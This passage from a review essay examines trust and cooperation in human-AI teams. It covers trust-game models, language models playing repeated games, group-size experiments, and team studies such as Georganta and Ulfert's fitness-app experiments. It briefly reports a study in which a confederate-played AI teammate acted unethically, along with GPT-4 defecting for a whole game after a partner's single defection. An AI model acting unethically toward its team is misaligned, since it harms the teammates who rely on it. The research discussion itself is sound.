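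The first test used data from a game theory competition in which both players were people. In the original study, 116 students from a business school's participant pool played 240 games, with a new partner each time. Razin and Feigh kept the 106 games in which trustors would gain if their trust was honoured and lose if it was betrayed. They used 47 of these to fit their models and 59 to test them.

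The selfish equilibrium predicted behaviour better than its reputation suggests. On its own it accounted for about 75% of the variation in how often trustors trusted, and almost 98% of the variation in how often trustees honoured that trust. For trustors, the interdependence measures improved on it, and the best predictors were the trust index and how much the trustee stood to gain by being trustworthy. For trustees, the equilibrium remained the strongest predictor, followed by a tendency to help whichever player was worse off.

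Part of the improvement for trustors may come from the form of the measures. Ties aside, the equilibrium predicts that either everyone or nobody will trust, whereas the index can take any value in between, which helps when predicting a percentage. The data also could not show which kind of control mattered. In these games, a trustor who held back got the same payoff whatever the trustee would have done, which makes partner control and joint control equal. The trustor's own control and the trust index were so closely correlated (97%) that Razin and Feigh had to drop one. They kept the index because it gave stronger results.

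The second test added machines and removed the restriction on payoffs. Razin and Feigh recruited 60 people online in March 2021 and gave each of them eight written scenarios from a set of 34. Half of each participant's scenarios involved another person, such as a friend who suggests a way round the traffic, and half involved a machine, such as a robot giving directions in a fire. Each scenario came with a table of payoffs, which Razin and Feigh generated at random within limits that suited the scenario. Participants chose whether to trust the person or machine.

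The equilibrium now accounted for only 55.6% of the variation in choices. Simple regressions classified up to 75% of them correctly. Two machine-learning methods that used only the interdependence measures reached 92% and 100%, but these figures were measured on the whole data set, including the choices the methods had learned from. The method that scored 100% classifies a choice by looking for similar ones, so it can score perfectly on stored data by finding the choice itself. Errors were significantly higher when Razin and Feigh tested the methods on choices held back from the fitting. The interdependence measures still did better than the game-theoretic strategies, most of which were little better than guessing, and this ranking is more believable than the percentages.

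A simpler model, a decision tree, suggests what people responded to. It used joint control first, then what the trustee would gain by being trustworthy, then the trust index, and it classified 70% of the choices correctly. Partner control by itself was the least useful of the interdependence measures, as the earlier repair bill example suggests.

The measures fitted choices about people and machines almost equally well, which Razin and Feigh take as support for a single account of both. But most participants said they paid more attention to the table than to the story, especially as they went through more scenarios, and a payoff of −100 looks the same whether a robot or a friend is responsible for it. Because the design gave people little besides payoffs to go on, it was good at isolating the effect of payoffs but poorly suited to detecting anything special about machines.

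Razin and Feigh acknowledge a rival explanation from experiments by Dunning and colleagues, in which people trusted strangers partly because distrust would have cast doubt on the stranger's character. Few people have that concern about a navigation app, so if respect explains much of the trust between strangers, trust in machines will need a different theory. Razin and Feigh leave this question to later work. They also point out that people who trust a robot may be trusting the company that sells it, its engineers and the laws that govern them. The robot is then one member of a network, and a two-player payoff table cannot show which member people trust.

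### Language models as players

In these studies, the machine either followed a short list of rules or existed only in a story. A language model can play the games itself, and it may respond to the history of play in ways its developers did not program. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had models play repeated games in which each player had two choices. The models played against one another, simple scripted strategies and people.

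In the study's first version (2023), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten-round games without human players. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and less well in games that require coordination. If its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game.

The crew-lending game shows the losses such a strategy can cause. Suppose GPT-4 schedules crews for one base, and the other base keeps its crew by mistake in the first of ten weeks. The totals depend on what both sides do for the remaining nine weeks.

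| After the mistake | GPT-4's base | Other base | Both bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lend | 27 | 31 | 58 |
| GPT-4 keeps, the other lends | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Both keep | 9 | 13 | 22 |

An unforgiving model scores very well with a partner who keeps cooperating, but poorly with one who retaliates. Ranking models by their own scores could therefore favour one that nobody would want as a colleague. A two-player experiment can test for forgiveness because a researcher can script the partner to defect exactly once and then cooperate, so any later defection by the model must be a response to that one defection.

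GPT-4 coordinated poorly in a game where both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns, but GPT-4 failed to match a partner who alternated. Suppose two rescue bases train together once a week, and a session is worth 3 points to the host and 2 to the visitor. If they alternate for ten weeks, each gets 25 points. If one base alternates while the other always stays home, they meet only five times. The base that stays home gets 15 points and the other gets 10, so both do worse even though their interests largely agree.

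Akata and colleagues changed this behaviour without retraining the model. GPT-4 coordinated better, including with people, when they asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. A model's apparent character in a game may therefore depend on a line in its instructions. In a human-AI team, a change to the prompt could likewise alter how the AI cooperates while its name and interface stay the same.

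Later work gives further reason not to generalise from one model. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which penalties fell over the rounds for Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, a sign of growing cooperation. Some GPT-4o players cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese. The payoffs were the same in every language, so they cannot explain the difference. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models are becoming more alike in how they compete but not in how they cooperate.

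The results of an experiment that pairs people with a single model may therefore apply only to that model, not to AI in general. Having each person play with several models, as in the block design described earlier, would help to separate the effects of a particular model from those of AI in general. Even then, a short game differs greatly from the uses its designers have in mind. In a statement from Helmholtz Munich, the research centre where she works, Akata looks forward to AI that could encourage patients to keep taking their medication. Such a patient may also listen to a doctor, a pharmacist and a sister who stopped taking the same pills, and a game between one person and one machine leaves these people out.

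People also behave differently when they know that a model is choosing. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran a large online experiment with two-player economic games, in which ChatGPT sometimes decided in place of a participant's partner. When it did, participants were less fair, trusting and trustworthy, and they cooperated and coordinated less. The games stayed the same, so the design isolates the effect of replacing the person who decides.

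The fall in coordination is the most surprising of these results, because when both players want the same outcome, a participant gains nothing by treating ChatGPT worse than a person. People may have found its choices harder to predict. That could also explain the lower trust, or people might feel less obliged to someone who is not making the decision.

Dvorak and colleagues studied interactions with a language model that affect other people, so a participant who withheld money from ChatGPT could leave a human partner worse off. The game formally had two players, but one of them combined a model that made the choices with a person who bore the consequences. Researchers cannot tell from a single transfer whether the participant distrusted the model, cared less about the person, or had forgotten that the person was there.

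## Game experiments that vary the number of players

Economists have tested whether results from pairs hold in larger groups by running the same game with two people and then with more. All the players were human and most were students, so these experiments provide no evidence about machines themselves, but they come closer than any other evidence to isolating the effect of group size.

### The minimum-effort game

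Suppose a rescue helicopter cannot take off until the pilot, the medic and the mechanic are all ready. Hurrying takes effort, and if one of them is slow, the other two have hurried for nothing. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, turned this kind of problem into a game. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned:

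$0.60 + $0.20 × lowest effort in the group − $0.10 × own effort

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

A player does best by matching the lowest effort among the others, and everyone earns most if all choose 7. Nobody has to give anything up for the group, so this is coordination rather than cooperation. Trust directly affects the decision in this game, although the National Academies committee thought that trust in coordination mostly benefits the relationship. A player who chooses 7 earns $1.30 if everyone else does too but only $0.10 if anyone chooses 1, while choosing 1 guarantees $0.70. The exposure and improvement conditions therefore both hold, even though the players' interests agree.

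*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes an experiment in which groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds and normally learned only the group's lowest effort after each. Their first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of the students had reached an effort of 1. When the experimenters then made effort free, 84% of players immediately chose 7, and 96% did so by the fifth round, so they evidently understood the game. When effort became costly again, 84% reached 1 within five rounds.

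Some of the same people then played in pairs for the same payoffs. Of the 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached the best outcome. These players had just taken part in a large group's collapse, so it is unlikely that the group collapsed because they were unusually cautious or confused.

The two players also had to stay together. When people changed partners every round, their efforts drifted with no clear trend. In a lasting pair, someone who chooses 7 and learns that the lowest effort was 4 knows exactly what the partner did. Choosing 7 again instead of dropping to 4 costs $0.30 if the partner stays at 4. If the partner then moves up to 7, the player who kept choosing 7 earns $0.30 more in every later round than if both had stayed at 4. In a group of 15, choosing 7 again achieves nothing until every player who chose a lower effort moves up. Crawford notes that only the players in lasting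 pairs seemed to consider how their choices would influence what others did next.

### Why one cautious player matters more in a large group

If each of the other players independently chooses 7 with probability 0.9 and otherwise chooses 1, the chance that they all choose 7 is 0.9 in a two-player game. In a fifteen-player game, it falls to 0.9^14, or about 0.23.

| Players | Chance that all the others choose 7 | Average earnings from choosing 7 | Confidence needed in each of the others |
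|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | $1.18 | 50% |
| 3 | 81% | $1.07 | 71% |
| 8 | 48% | $0.67 | 91% |
| 15 | 23% | $0.37 | 95% |

Choosing 1 always earns $0.70, so choosing 7 is better in groups of up to seven and worse in groups of eight or more. This calculation assumes that each player's reliability stays the same as the group grows. A researcher who saw a player choose 7 in a pair and 1 in a group of eight might conclude that the player trusted her new colleagues less, when she could have the same confidence in each of them.

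Later experiments tested group sizes between two and fourteen. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the lowest efforts that groups had reached by the fifth round in several studies of the game.

| Players | Groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
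| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Results from pairs overpredict how often larger groups succeed, even after allowing for the greater chance that a larger group includes a cautious person. If a pair succeeds whenever both members are willing to choose 7, a success rate of 86% implies that about 93% of people are willing. All members would then be willing in about 80% of groups of three and 64% of groups of six. The actual success rates were 18% and zero. People are probably less willing to choose 7 in larger groups because they expect the others to be more cautious.

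The fall from 86% to 18% fits Simmel's claim that the third member matters more than any later one. The share of groups that sank to an effort of 1 fits the claim less well. It rose by 32 points from two players to three and by 43 points from three to six, although the second increase adds three players rather than one.

Large groups do not always settle on the lowest effort. In another set of games that Crawford describes, the same experimenters paid players according to the group's median effort. Most of these games had nine players, so one cautious player could hardly move the median. With few exceptions, the groups converged completely on their initial median. Large groups did so badly in the first game because everyone's pay depended on the lowest effort.

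### Growing a large group from a pair

If pairs coordinate well and large groups badly, a large group might do better by starting as a pair. Weber tested this with students in groups of 12. Five groups played at full size from the start, and the lowest effort fell to 1 in all five. Twelve other groups began with two players and added the rest, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everybody knew. In nine of these groups, but not the other three, the newcomers had seen the lowest effort in every earlier round.

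All three groups with uninformed newcomers had fallen to a lowest effort of 1 by the time they had eight members. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three still had a lowest effort of 7 when the twelfth player joined, three had fallen to between 3 and 5, and three had fallen to 1. This evidence is limited because the advantage over groups that began at full size was only marginally significant when Weber counted each group as one observation.

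In one group, the lowest effort had dropped by one when new members joined, so several players came to expect another drop and lowered their own efforts in advance. In a follow-up experiment, Weber let a "manager" decide when to add people, and all four managers added them too fast. Two managers started again, added people more slowly, and succeeded.

The pair's good record helped partly because the old members knew that the newcomers had seen it. If the coordinator and the search system have worked well together for a year, showing the pilot their record may not be enough for all three to work well together. The coordinator also has to know that he has seen it, or she may become cautious because she expects him to be.

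### Two sellers and four

Sellers who hold back production to keep the price up are cooperating with each other, at their customers' expense. In a Cournot market, each seller decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose production costs nothing and the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units produced. The sellers earn the most as a group if they produce 60 units in total, but each could earn more by secretly producing extra.

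| Sellers | Each one's profit if all hold back | Profit of one who cheats | Each one's profit if all act selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,800 | $2,025 | $1,600 |
| 4 | $900 | $1,406 | $576 |

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran markets with two, three, four and five sellers and compared output with the selfish level. They found some collusion with two sellers. Markets with three sellers tended to produce at about the selfish level. Markets with four or five were never collusive and typically produced at or above that level.

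This comparison changes the incentives as well as the number of people. In the example, cheating raises a seller's profit by 12.5% in a market of two and by 56% in a market of four. But colluding instead of acting selfishly raises profits by the same percentages, so the four sellers also have more to lose from failing to cooperate.

Markets in which sellers set prices allow a cleaner test, because theory can predict the same price for any number of competitors. *Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) reviews two experiments on such markets from the 1960s, one by Fouraker and Siegel and one by Dolbear and colleagues. In both, prices were higher when there were fewer sellers.

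The result for output has held up fairly well in the later studies that *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) lists. Roux and Thöni again found more collusion with two sellers than with four. Fonseca and colleagues found that collusion increased when the number of sellers fell from six to four, and again from four to two. Waichman and colleagues found more collusion with two sellers than with three, but the difference was not significant among the managers in their study. In all of these comparisons the sellers could not communicate, and in Roux and Thöni's they also could not punish one another.

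### When larger groups give more

In public goods experiments, each player divides tokens between a private account and a group account. Suppose a token is worth 1 to its owner in the private account, while a token in the group account pays 0.75 to every member, including the contributor. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.25. Economists call the 0.75 the marginal per capita return.

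If each member's return from a contributed token stays at 0.75, the token produces 3 in total for a group of four and 7.5 for a group of ten, and the contributor loses 0.25 in both. But with many real benefits, each person's share shrinks as the group grows. If a token always produces 3 in total, each member gets 0.75 in a group of four and 0.30 in a group of ten, so the contributor's loss rises from 0.25 to 0.70.

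Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the two changes by running groups of four and ten at each return. Nosenzo and colleagues give the average share of their tokens that players contributed:

| Return to each member | Four players | Ten players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50% | 46% |
| 0.30 | 13% | 29% |

Contributions averaged 50% with four players at a return of 0.75 and 29% with ten players at 0.30. The lower return, rather than the larger group, explains most of this difference, because ten players at 0.75 gave nearly as much as four. Isaac and Walker concluded that the number of players had no effect of its own. At a return of 0.30, however, contributions rose from 13% with four players to 29% with ten, and Nosenzo and colleagues found this rise statistically significant when they retested the data. This suggests that larger groups give more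 when the return is low.

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the test to groups of 100. At a return of 0.30, contributions rose from 18% with four players to 40% with 100, and at 0.75 they stayed between 38% and 44% at every group size. Zelmer's 2003 analysis of 27 public goods experiments also found that contributions rose modestly with group size. People who care about the other players have more reason to contribute when each token helps more of them.

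Few of these experiments included pairs. Nosenzo and colleagues therefore had 364 students play ten rounds in groups that stayed together. At a return of 0.30, groups of eight contributed 23% and groups of four 11%. At 0.75, pairs contributed 72%, groups of three 55%, groups of four 65% and groups of eight 49%. Pairs contributed significantly more than groups of three or eight, but not significantly more than groups of four, so contributions at this return declined with group size, but unevenly.

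Pairs contributed more on average because they sustained their contributions for longer. In the first round at 0.75, players contributed between 71% and 77% whatever the size of their group. Pairs then stayed near that level until the ninth round, while contributions in the larger groups declined, fastest in the groups of eight. In the last round, contributions dropped in groups of every size. This fits the theory that answering a refusal to cooperate with another refusal works better in a pair than in a larger group.

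A study of pairs could not have found the opposite effect at the low return. With two players, a token that pays 0.30 to each produces only 0.60 in total, so keeping it is better for the pair as well as for its owner. At this return, private and shared interests conflict only with four or more players.

In a prisoner's dilemma, researchers can vary the number of players while holding constant both what a player gives up by helping and the total benefit of that help. Marwell and Schmitt did this with two and three players in 1972, and Bonacich and colleagues did it with three, six and nine in 1976. Both teams found less cooperation in the larger groups. Kollock later noted in a review that the decline soon levels off in some experiments.

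### Which results carry over

People's first response to a set of payoffs seems to carry over best across group sizes. At the high return, pairs and groups of eight made nearly the same opening contributions. Groups of four and groups of eight both gave much more at a return of 0.75 than at 0.30. A short experiment with pairs may therefore be a fair guide to how people begin in larger groups.

The behavior of pairs is a poor guide to what larger groups can sustain. Pairs that stayed together reached the best outcome in the minimum-effort game, colluded in markets and maintained their contributions, while larger groups mostly did not. The exceptions came from rules that based pay on the median choice, brought in informed newcomers, or made the benefit grow with the group. Talking may also help, though Weber notes that large groups still find coordination difficult when they can communicate.

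A machine could change these results if people were sure what it would do. In the eight-player game above, each of the others chooses 7 with probability 0.9. If a program that always chooses 7 replaces one of them, the chance that all the others choose 7 rises from 48% to 53%, just above the 50% needed to make 7 the better choice. But if the players are only 80% sure that the program will choose 7, that chance falls to 43% and they should choose 1. In a test with one person and the program, 80% would be well above the 50% needed, and the person should choose 7.

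## Experiments with human-AI teams of three or more

A news report by Hedrih (2024), *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds*, says that people working in pairs trust a human teammate more than an AI, while people working in threes find the two about equally trustworthy. The report is based on two experiments by Georganta and Ulfert (2024), described in *Would you trust an AI team member?*. If team size caused the difference, findings about trust from pairs could mislead anyone planning a larger team. However, the experiments don't establish the cause, and the difference itself is less certain than the headline suggests.

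### The same task in twos and threes

Students imagined that they worked for a smartphone company and planned a fitness app, once for students and once for people over 65. For each of six features, the team discussed three options by text chat and chose one. Only one member's instructions contained the clue to the right option, so members had to share what they knew. The first experiment had 247 pairs, each with a designer and a software developer. The second had 106 teams of three, which added a marketing expert.

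Georganta and Ulfert used no AI in the experiment because they judged that chatbots could not yet hold a natural conversation. Instead, a student played the developer in every team, and the researchers told just under half of the teams that the developer was an AI. All the developers, including those presented as human, practised the same rules for writing like a chatbot, such as sticking to facts and avoiding emotion, so the label was the only planned difference between the two kinds of team. The results show how people respond to the idea of an AI teammate, and people might trust a real system more or less than they trusted these students.

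The other members rated their cognitive and affective trust in the developer, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Cognitive trust is the belief that a teammate is competent and reliable. Affective trust rests on feelings of closeness.

| Trust in the developer | Developer labelled AI | Developer labelled human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, cognitive | 3.95 | 4.25 | 0.30 |
| Pairs, affective | 3.40 | 3.51 | 0.11 |
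| Teams of three, cognitive | 3.93 | 3.95 | 0.02 |
| Teams of three, affective | 3.21 | 3.44 | 0.23 |

Only the gap of 0.30 was statistically significant. It is a little over a third of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen designer with a "human" partner would report more cognitive trust than one from the other kind of pair about 60% of the time. The gap in affective trust was larger in the teams of three than in the pairs, so the headline finding fits only cognitive trust.

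The gap in cognitive trust also closed in an unexpected way, since people seem to have trusted the "human" developer less in teams of three, rather than trusting the "AI" developer more. The "human" developer scored 4.25 in pairs and 3.95 in teams of three, while the "AI" developer scored about the same in both experiments (3.95 and 3.93). Georganta and Ulfert suggest that employers might do best to introduce AI teammates into teams with at least two people, but these figures give little reason to expect that people would trust the AI more there.

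An effect can be significant in one experiment but not in another and still be about the same size in both. Here the two gaps in cognitive trust differ by 0.28, with a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.59, based on a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads. The experiments are therefore compatible with a large effect of the third member and, barely, with no effect.

People's identification with their team followed a different pattern. On a scale that ran up to 7, designers in pairs averaged 4.66 with an "AI" partner and 5.23 with a "human" one. In teams of three, the averages were 5.30 with an "AI" teammate and 5.28 in all-human teams. Teams with an "AI" therefore scored higher when they had three members than two, while all-human teams scored about the same at both sizes. That makes sense if people find it easier to feel part of a team with a machine when another person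 is also in it. The evidence for this change is about as uncertain as the evidence on cognitive trust.

### Size or composition?

Enlarging a human-AI team means adding people, AI systems or both, which also changes the team's composition. Georganta and Ulfert added a person, so their result could mean that any third member makes the AI label matter less, for example by giving people more to attend to. It could also mean that only a second human has this effect, perhaps by giving people someone to identify with.

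An experiment with one person and two AI systems could help distinguish these explanations. If the gap closed there too, a second human would not be necessary to close it. Hughes and Habli list four papers that tested both one person with two AIs and two people with one AI, using tasks such as reconnaissance photography, disaster relief and the football video game *Rocket League*. Those designs vary the mix of people and AIs but keep team size at three, so the researchers would have needed to add pairs doing the same task to test the effect of size as well.

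Georganta and Ulfert's experiments also differed in other ways. All the pairs came from one German university, while more than a third of the people in the teams of three came from a Dutch one. Each member of a pair held six clues and each member of a team of three held four, so a developer in a pair was responsible for more of the answer. The main tests used trust ratings taken after the second planning meeting for pairs, but after the first for teams of three. Georganta and Ulfert randomly assigned people to an "AI" or "human" team within each experiment, but not to a pair or a team of three.

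RC Trust's *When AI joins a team, team dynamics change* describes a design that avoids some of these problems. Small teams first brainstormed together, and then either a person or an AI joined as the third member. All the teams grew to the same size, so the comparison isolates the effect of the kind of newcomer. Teams with an AI were less cohesive, and their members identified less with the team. People also identified less with the AI than with their human teammates, but they felt no less psychological safety, meaning they were no more afraid to speak up.

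This conflicts with the equal identification scores in Georganta and Ulfert's teams of three. One possible reason is that the brainstormers were already a team when the AI joined, whereas the app planners met all their teammates at once. People may accept an AI more readily as a founding member than as a newcomer. The tasks also differed. The app planners needed the developer's clues to get the right answer, while the brainstormers could ignore a new member's ideas.

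### Trust from the other side of the screen

Students played the "AI" developers in Georganta and Ulfert's experiment, so the researchers could ask them how much they trusted their partners. In pairs, students playing an AI rated their cognitive trust in the designer at 3.92 and their affective trust at 3.29, compared with 4.17 and 3.59 for students playing a human developer. The designer was human in both cases, and the developers differed only in the role they played. Hedrih therefore misdescribes this result in reporting that developers had more trust when their teammate was human.

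The designers may have written more curtly to a partner they thought was a machine, and the student reading the messages may have noticed. Playing a machine could also make people feel detached from the team, regardless of what others write to them. Researchers could check the first explanation by showing the designers' chat messages to readers who don't know which label the designers had seen. If those readers found the messages to an "AI" colder, the label would have changed the conversation as well as people's opinion of their partner.

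Georganta and Ulfert had a simpler account, in which people trust an AI less because they see it as less trustworthy, that is, less able, honest or concerned for the team. In their statistical model of the pairs, the AI label lowered perceived trustworthiness by 0.19 points. Each point of perceived trustworthiness went with 0.69 points more trust, so the label reduced trust by about 0.13 points through this route. The 95% interval for this reduction only just excludes zero. The paper's table of simple correlations also shows almost no correlation between the label and perceived trustworthiness (0.01), which is hard to reconcile with the model.

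In the teams of three, the researchers also measured trust in the team as a whole. People who trusted their individual teammates more also trusted the team more, with or without an "AI" member. But two people in the same team barely agreed on how much they trusted it. Only about 11% of the variation in their ratings lay between teams, which chance could explain. After one short project, people may not yet have formed a shared opinion of their team.

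### A colleague's opinion of the AI

In the mountain rescue, the pilot distrusted the search system because of what the coordinator said about it. *You, Me, and the AI* (Erengin, Briker and de Jong, 2024) tested whether a human teammate's view of an AI affects someone else's trust in it. The research included an online experiment about an AI without a body, with participants who had work experience, and a study of how people behaved towards a robot when money was at stake.

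In both, people's trust in the AI closely followed their human teammate's, but this relation disappeared when they considered the teammate less trustworthy. One would expect this if people treat a teammate's opinion as evidence and give it more weight when they trust that teammate.

The study with the robot was observational, so agreement alone would not show that people influenced each other. Two people who watch the same robot make the same mistake will both trust it less, even if they never speak. But then their views should match whether or not they trust each other. Agreement in the study depended on trust between the two people, which suggests influence, though people who trust each other may also be alike in other ways, such as how they feel about robots.

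This influence also makes it harder to tell how much the AI's own behaviour matters. Suppose two colleagues each base half of their trust on what they see the AI do and half on the other's opinion. If both see it fail and each lowers their trust by 10 points as a result, learning that the other has also lost trust will lower it further. If only one sees the failure, her colleague's unchanged opinion will raise her trust again. The same mistake could therefore affect trust differently depending on how many people noticed it.

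An AI's behaviour may also affect how people see their human colleagues. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* describes an experiment with teams of two people and an AI, in which a confederate of the researchers played the AI. Over three missions, the AI did something either ethical or unethical. After each mission, the researchers measured trust in both the AI and the human teammate, including how closely people monitored them and how much they feared them. The unethical actions affected nearly all the measures of trust. Asking about both teammates is useful because someone who sees an AI cheat might wonder whether the colleague who worked with it knew.

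Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, observe that researchers typically measure only how much people trust the AI and leave out mutual trust within the team. In a team of two people and one AI, a study that asks each person only about the AI misses how much each person trusts the other. Georganta and Ulfert did ask about this, and found no sign that an "AI" developer changed how much the designer and the marketing expert trusted each other.

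### What people say to each other when an AI is present

A questionnaire may miss changes that show up in conversation. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed the chats of 37 teams of three students and 37 teams made up of two students and GPT-4. The teams imagined that they had crash-landed on the moon or in a frozen wilderness, and had 20 minutes to rank 15 salvaged items by their value for survival. Unlike the "AI" developers in the fitness app experiments, GPT-4 wrote its own messages.

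GPT-4's messages averaged about 31 words, compared with eight or nine for students, although its instructions asked for short replies. The paper's table swaps two of these averages, but its text and statistical tests make clear which belongs to the AI. GPT-4 also used more leadership and planning language than the students, said "we" more often and "I" less often, and repeated itself more. When a student in one team wrote "fire" to praise the group's work, the AI took the word literally and explained that fire cannot burn on the moon.

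The students in these teams used more social words than students in all-human teams, about 12.6% of their words compared with 9.6%. Choi and colleagues concluded that the students took on a more social role while the AI led the reasoning. They also noticed that once students had spotted the AI, they began to treat it as a "secretary", asking it to read back the list or say which items were left. These instructions may partly explain the higher percentage, because a dictionary-based count could class several words in a request like "Please tell us the list again" as polite or social.

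The evidence for the change is also weaker than it looks. Students with an AI did not use significantly more polite words, words about communication or first-person plurals such as "we", so the conclusion depends mainly on the one broad category. The test for that category treated more than 2,600 pieces of text as independent observations, although they came from 74 teams.

When GPT-4 replaced the third student, each remaining student had one human teammate instead of two, so the students' language could have changed because the AI was there or because a person was missing. Adding teams of two students with no AI would separate these explanations. If these pairs talked much as students did with GPT-4 present, the AI would have had little effect on how the students dealt with each other.

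### Words that spread from an AI

Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, tracked particular words to see whether an AI's language passes into conversation between people. In their first experiment, 97 participants answered five customer complaints using ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to be either warm or formal. Some participants therefore read "sorry" many times, while others read "regarding". Each participant then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version the participant had used.

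People naturally repeat words from a task they have just done, so the researchers compared each participant's speech with both their own chat and the chat of someone who had used the other version. The average remark shared 3.00 words with the participant's own chat and 2.79 with the other person's. The AI's style therefore accounted for about one extra word in every five remarks.

The effect is small, and it is well described as a chain of pairs, in which a person talks with an AI and then with another person. But a study that ended with the chat would have missed it. The interview was also too short to show whether the interviewer picked up the words as well, which would have to happen for an AI's phrasing to spread through an organisation.

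In the second experiment, twenty teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests, working out hidden rules from patterns of gems. A recorded voice interrupted at fixed times, either with useful hints or with misleading or irrelevant clues. The voice sounded human in half of the teams and robotic in the other half. The researchers counted how often people adopted the voice's name for something after hearing it, and compared this with their names for things the voice had not just mentioned.

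| Voice | Rise in use of its names for the main parts of the puzzle |
|---|---|
| Human-sounding, helpful | 15 percentage points |
| Human-sounding, unhelpful | 11 percentage points |
| Robotic, helpful | 6 percentage points |
| Robotic, unhelpful | about none |

These increases are sums of effects in the paper's statistical model. Riedl and colleagues write that teams with an unhelpful AI resisted its names for the main parts of the puzzle, but the model supports this only when the AI had a robotic voice. The AI's voice seems to have mattered at least as much as the quality of its advice. Most participants did not regard the AI as a member of the team, so people may adopt a machine's vocabulary without accepting it as a teammate.

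Teams also talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned. That is less surprising, since people trying to solve a puzzle will naturally discuss a hint about it. Riedl and colleagues accept that written instructions would probably have similar effects, but they argue that generative AI differs because it produces too much varied text for anyone to check it all beforehand.

Teams with the unhelpful robotic voice used many words that suggest unity, while teams with the unhelpful human-sounding voice seldom said "we". The researchers think that people can unite against an outsider that is obviously a machine but find it harder to exclude one that sounds like a person. This resembles Simmel's example of two servants who unite against their employer, which cannot happen in a pair. Although this is the researchers' most interesting claim about groups, it has the least support, because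 they counted pronouns across only five teams in each condition, and a couple of talkative teams could have produced the pattern.

According to a questionnaire, the teams also differed in how much their members agreed on strategy. The statistics reported for this result are inconsistent, because the test value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002 but the paper gives 0.041. The test also counted 69 individuals instead of 20 teams. Because every team heard the voice, the experiment cannot show how well any of them would have agreed or got on without it.

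An earlier experiment with robots gives firmer evidence that a machine can change how people treat one another. In *Vulnerable Robots Positively Shape Human Conversational Dynamics in a Human–Robot Team* (Traeger, Sebo and colleagues, 2020), 51 groups of three people played a game with a small robot. The robot made vulnerable remarks, such as admitting a mistake, in some groups, and made neutral remarks or said nothing in others. People with the vulnerable robot talked to each other more, shared the conversation somewhat more equally and viewed their group more positively.

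Comparing the vulnerable robot with a silent one isolates the effect of what the robot says, because a robot is present in both conditions. The researchers measured how the vulnerable remarks affected conversation among the three people. A test with one person could have shown whether the remarks made the robot more or less likeable, but not whether they improved conversation between people. However, the robot followed a script, and each group met only once. Colleagues who heard a robot apologise every day for a year might respond less warmly.

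### Where the machine sits in the network

Teams of three or more can also differ in who communicates with whom. Hughes and Habli distinguish teams in which messages pass through one central member, teams in which they travel up and down a hierarchy, and teams in which everyone talks freely. A pair has only one line of communication, so experiments with pairs cannot show whether a machine's position in the network matters.

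Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments*, studied coordination in a game with 4,000 people in networks of 20 players. Each player had to choose a colour different from those of their neighbours, and could see only the neighbours' colours. In most networks, three of the players were simple programs. The researchers varied how often the programs chose a colour at random and where they were placed in the network.

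A constructed example shows how random moves can help. Four rescue bases, A, B, C and D, stand in a line along a valley. Each must use one of two radio channels and avoid its neighbours' channels. A and D use channel 1, while B and C use channel 2, so B and C interfere with each other. If B switches to channel 1, it will interfere with A instead, and C has the same problem with D. So bases that switch only when doing so reduces their own interference will stay stuck.

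Now suppose a program runs base B and switches to channel 1 at random. A can then escape the interference by moving to channel 2. The channels are now 2, 1, 2, 1, and no bases interfere with each other. Reaching this solution required B to make a move that did not help it at the time.

Two bases alone could never get stuck in this way, because the interference would end as soon as either one switched. Someone who tested the program with only one person would find that its random moves served no purpose and would probably remove them.

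In the experiment, programs that occupied central positions and acted with a small amount of randomness reduced the median time to a solution by 55.6%. Part of the benefit came from changes in how the human players responded to one another, including players not directly connected to the programs. The players all wanted the same outcome and the programs could not talk, so the result concerns coordination and has little to do with trust. It is still a clear case where the value of a machine's behaviour depends on the size of the group and the machine's place in it.

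### One person with AI, two people with AI

A field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble comes closest to ordinary work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) asked 776 of the company's professionals to develop ideas for real product needs. They randomly assigned people to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without a generative AI tool. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

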